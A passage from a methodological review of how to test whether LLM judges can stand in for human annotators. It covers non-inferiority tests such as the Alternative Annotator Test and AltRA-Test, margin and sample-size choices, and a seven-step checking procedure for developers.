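Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned these requirements into a procedure. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and so does the judge. The researcher leaves out one person and measures how well that person and the judge each match the others. When the labels are categories, the score on an item is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. Two proportions summarise the comparison with person *j*:

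ρ(judge) = share of items where the judge scores at least as high as person *j*

ρ(person) = share of items where person *j* scores at least as high as the judge

Ties count towards both. The judge wins against person *j* if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that

ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε

where ε is the margin. The test statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where d is ρ(person) − ρ(judge), s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. The researcher repeats this for every person, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

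Suppose Ann is the person left out and there are 100 items. Ann and the judge tie on 73, the judge scores higher on 12 and Ann on 15. Then ρ(judge) is 0.85, ρ(person) is 0.88 and d is 0.03. With a margin of 0.2, t is −3.3 and the judge wins easily. With a margin of 0.1, t is −1.3, which isn't significant, so the judge doesn't win. Testing the judge against several people gives it several chances to win by luck. To allow for this, a correction lowers the p-value needed for a win, from 0.05 to about 0.02 with three people.

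Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They reason that replacing experts saves more money and that experts' labels are more reliable. But these margins give the judge the most leeway on expert work, where a wrong label may do the most harm. Researchers may set a different margin if they can justify it, and their choice largely determines whether a judge passes. The four judges in one analysis failed on every dataset but one when the margin was below 0.05, and passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3.

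The margin also determines how many items people need to label. Suppose the judge is exactly as good as the person left out, and their scores differ on a quarter of the items. For an 80% chance of winning that one comparison, the judge needs about 1.55 / ε² items:

| Margin (ε) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 39 |
| 0.15 | 69 |
| 0.10 | 155 |
| 0.05 | about 620 |
| 0.02 | about 3,900 |

Correcting for several comparisons raises these numbers somewhat. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, but in their data a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150 items. A sample of that size can show that a judge is not much worse than a person, but it is too small to show that the judge is within two points of a person.

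Six models from 2024 or earlier were tested on ten datasets. On eight of them, at least one model passed with a basic prompt. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on a ninth, SummEval, where people rate summaries of news articles.

MT-Bench was the exception. GPT-4o matched the majority of experts on 68% of comparisons, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%. By the usual comparison, GPT-4o was as good as a person, yet it won against none of the three experts, even with a margin of 0.2. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, and most items had labels from just two experts. GPT-4o may have been as good as an expert, but there were too few labels to show it.

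A judge can also pass the test for the wrong reason. On SummEval, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave top scores about as often, and the only one that passed on this criterion with the basic prompt. Yet across all SummEval criteria, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight, so that a judge can't pass by repeating the most common one.

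### Replacing one label in every panel

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label many of the same items. Preference datasets often don't meet this requirement, because many people each contribute a few votes or the publisher removes the raters' identities. *AltRA-Test*, by a team that includes Calderon, Reichart and Dror, needs only three human labels per item, from any raters. Eleven of the 20 datasets it covers don't meet the requirements of the older tests.

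The procedure draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels, then replaces one label in each panel with the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of 300 repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

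This version is for panels of three. Larger panels have a smaller margin because one label affects them less. In MultiPref, human agreement is 0.28, so the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.072, which allows agreement in the mixed panels to fall to 0.208.

This limit is looser than it sounds. When a judge replaces one person in a panel of three, one of the three pairs is still two people, which dilutes the effect of a bad judge. If the judge uses each label as often as people do, panel agreement falls by two-thirds of the gap between human-human and judge-human agreement, so a fall of 0.072 means a gap of 0.108. A judge would be right at the limit if it agreed with people at 0.17 when they agreed with each other at 0.28.

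The table shows how the margin changes with human agreement and what happened when Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to reason first, supplied one label in three.

| Task | Human agreement | Margin | Agreement with Gemini in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of loneliness in a text | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.57 |
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.79 |
| Persuasiveness of an argument | 0.31 | 0.069 | 0.06 |
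| Preference between AI answers (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.33 |
| Preference between synthetic voices | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.02 |

All 11 text judges passed on the restaurant reviews, but none passed on loneliness or persuasiveness. On MultiPref, Gemini's labels raised agreement, while Llama 3.1 8B's labels lowered it to 0.12, far outside the margin.

With the default prompt, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35.3%). The pass rate rose to 47.3% when each judge used its best prompt, although trying up to five prompts on the same items also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on nine of 17, and GPT-5.6 Terra and the much smaller open model Gemma 3 12B each passed on eight.

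One dataset contains photographs whose correct labels are known, so it shows whether the test accepts the right judges. People labelled 94% of these photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, but it comes from a task on which people agree strongly and are usually right.

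About 100 items were often enough. Among the judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111, though this leaves out any judge that would have needed more than 300. In simulations, judges that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time on average. The simulated error settings were at least ten percentage points apart, so these rates are weak evidence about a judge that is only slightly worse than people.

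### What a pass leaves open

Most of the preference datasets in *AltRA-Test* have human agreement below 0.2. It is 0.12 for images and web page designs, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic voices. When people hardly agree, replacing one of them with anything makes little difference, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. *AltRA-Test* therefore recommends running the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. This makes the test least informative on much of the material that people collecting preference data would most like a model to label. Low agreement may mean that people want different things or have no stable preference, and developers should find out which before replacing human annotators with a model.

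Comparing a judge with people cannot reveal errors they share, such as when both accept a wrong answer because it is well written. Weaker raters make this problem worse. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge can pass because the people it is compared with are careless, and ask researchers to report how well those people agreed with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated the text labelling from 14 studies, acknowledges that its coders had no training, so its human baseline probably understates what a trained team would achieve.

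A judge can also match the whole pool of raters but not every group in it. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the panels came from all 123 raters. The researchers then ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters. These failures were narrow, and passing 13 tests is harder than passing one, so they are a reason to collect more labels from Latinx raters but don't prove that the models misjudge that group's views.

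### How many items people should share

Having several people label the same item costs money that could pay for labeling new items. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark based on intelligence reports, compromised by having three analysts all rate the same 100 items, plus about 50 different items each. This covered about 250 items with roughly 450 ratings, whereas full overlap would have covered only 150.

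The shared items were useful because they showed that one analyst was consistently stricter than the others. Without them, that analyst's 50 other items would have looked worse, rather than more strictly scored. At least two analysts agreed on 99% of the shared items, but all three agreed on only 63%. The average kappa was 0.24, in part because most items had received the same score, which lowers kappa.

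Experts' agreement on a very small set of shared items can be misleading. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports that four experts had an alpha of only 0.24 on the six counselling sessions they used to compare their standards, although 94% of their paired ratings were within one point. On larger sets of sessions that two experts had rated, a similar measure, the intraclass correlation, was 0.77 to 0.85. The six sessions varied little in quality, which made the experts look less reliable than they were. Testing a judge on only those six would have set a very low human standard for it to meet.

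The same people don't need to label every item. In the simulations for *AltRA-Test*, pass rates hardly changed when the number of items per person varied from one to all 200, with six labels on each item. But one or two items are too few to check whether a person is strict or careless. Where few people are available, having them all label the same set of about 100 random items seems a reasonable minimum.

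### Repeating a verdict is not enough

As the most position-biased judges showed, stable verdicts can still be poor. Tiwari (2026) tested this in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, using as judges two small open models that can run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A very small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times.

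Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. The correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama scored answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen almost 10.

Disagreement among the people can't explain this, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. That is high for open-ended answers scored on a 100-point scale, and most studies of human ratings find far less agreement. The judges are old and small, and GPT-2's answers are much weaker than those developers now need to evaluate, so the result doesn't predict how a frontier judge would do.

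Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had models and people read research abstracts and label whether they answered a given question. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.6, roughly three times their agreement with people. The human raters were a non-expert and a professional team. The models agreed with the professional team slightly better than the non-expert did, but the non-expert's kappa with the team was only 0.17, which is a very low standard.

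*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports the same pattern on human rights cases. Three LLM judges scored how comprehensive the legal reasoning was with an alpha of 0.41, while three people had an alpha of only 0.09. The LLM judges' correlations with the average human score were 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the LLM judges follow a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the average of three such inconsistent human scores is mostly noise, so even a perfect judge would probably reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with it.

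### Google's advice

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends that developers run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, which can expose a lenient judge. Finally, it recommends using several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two models score the same output.

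Comparing the judge with experts is the essential check. Large variation between runs is a useful warning, often of an unclear rubric, but small variation is not enough reason to trust a judge, as Tiwari's judges showed.

Google also suggests that teams can use agreement between models to notice when evaluation quality is slipping, without immediate human review. A sudden rise in disagreement is worth investigating. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that quality is holding up, because models often make the same mistakes, as the four safety judges did on the outputs of adversarial prompts. Teams that add a second model therefore still need people to check the judgments.

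### A checking procedure

The evidence supports the following procedure for a developer who wants to rely on a judge.

1. Write down what the judge is for, which errors matter and how large a shortfall is acceptable. Do this before collecting labels, since the same judge can pass with a margin of 0.2 and fail with 0.1. Choose the judge's prompt using other items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the same advice, because a prompt adjusted to fit the test items will look better on them than it is.

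2. Draw a random sample from the material on which the judge will work. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that estimates may not carry over when the raters or outputs in a test differ from those in real use. About 100 items are enough for a rough decision, and several hundred for a margin of five points. With three labels each, 100 items cost about $150 at 50 cents a label, or $4,800 at the $16 that a lawyer's judgment can cost.

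3. Add extra hard and adversarial cases, including some that the judge has passed as harmless. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, made sure that at least a third of the answers in its cross-check were ones that conflicted with those rights. The overall result then needs reweighting. Suppose 10% of real items are hard and people label 200 hard and 200 ordinary ones. If the judge agrees with them on 60% of the hard items and 90% of the ordinary ones, the plain average is 75%, but the rate in real use is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%.

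4. Have at least three qualified people label each item without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. Chen and colleagues trained their annotators on shared practice items, which they then threw away. People can review disagreements with the judge later, but they should keep their original labels. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, had annotators do this and found that they accepted many of the judge's labels after reading its reasons. It rightly warns against counting those verdicts as independent agreement. Raters should also be able to mark more than one answer as reasonable.

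5. Calculate human-human and judge-human agreement on the same items, with uncertainty ranges, and run a non-inferiority test. If people's agreement is below about 0.2, fix the question or the instructions first. If the judge's kappa with people is below about 0.4, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* considers it not worth using even with a correction. At that level, a human label with the judge's help is worth at most about 1.25 labels without it.

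6. Report the results separately for each criterion, type of item and group of raters. For *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two people and a judge checked 741 facts in meeting summaries. The judge matched human agreement on completeness but not on conciseness or faithfulness. Where both people disagreed with it, the judge was too lenient 84 times and too strict nine times, so a developer using it would overrate the summaries. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges scored whether two database entries referred to the same thing. Their overall correlations with people were 0.86 to 0.92, but with some prompts they fell to between 0.23 and 0.41 on entries that did match. People had given nearly all of those close to the top score, which leaves little for a correlation to measure, so a breakdown should show the raw scores too.

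7. Repeat the check when the judge or the judged models change. A new version of the judge, or a new prompt, can grade the old items, and the developer can compare its verdicts with the existing human labels at almost no cost. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 improved agreement in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues, but another update could just as well lower it. A new judged model needs new human labels, and so does a model that is still training against the judge.
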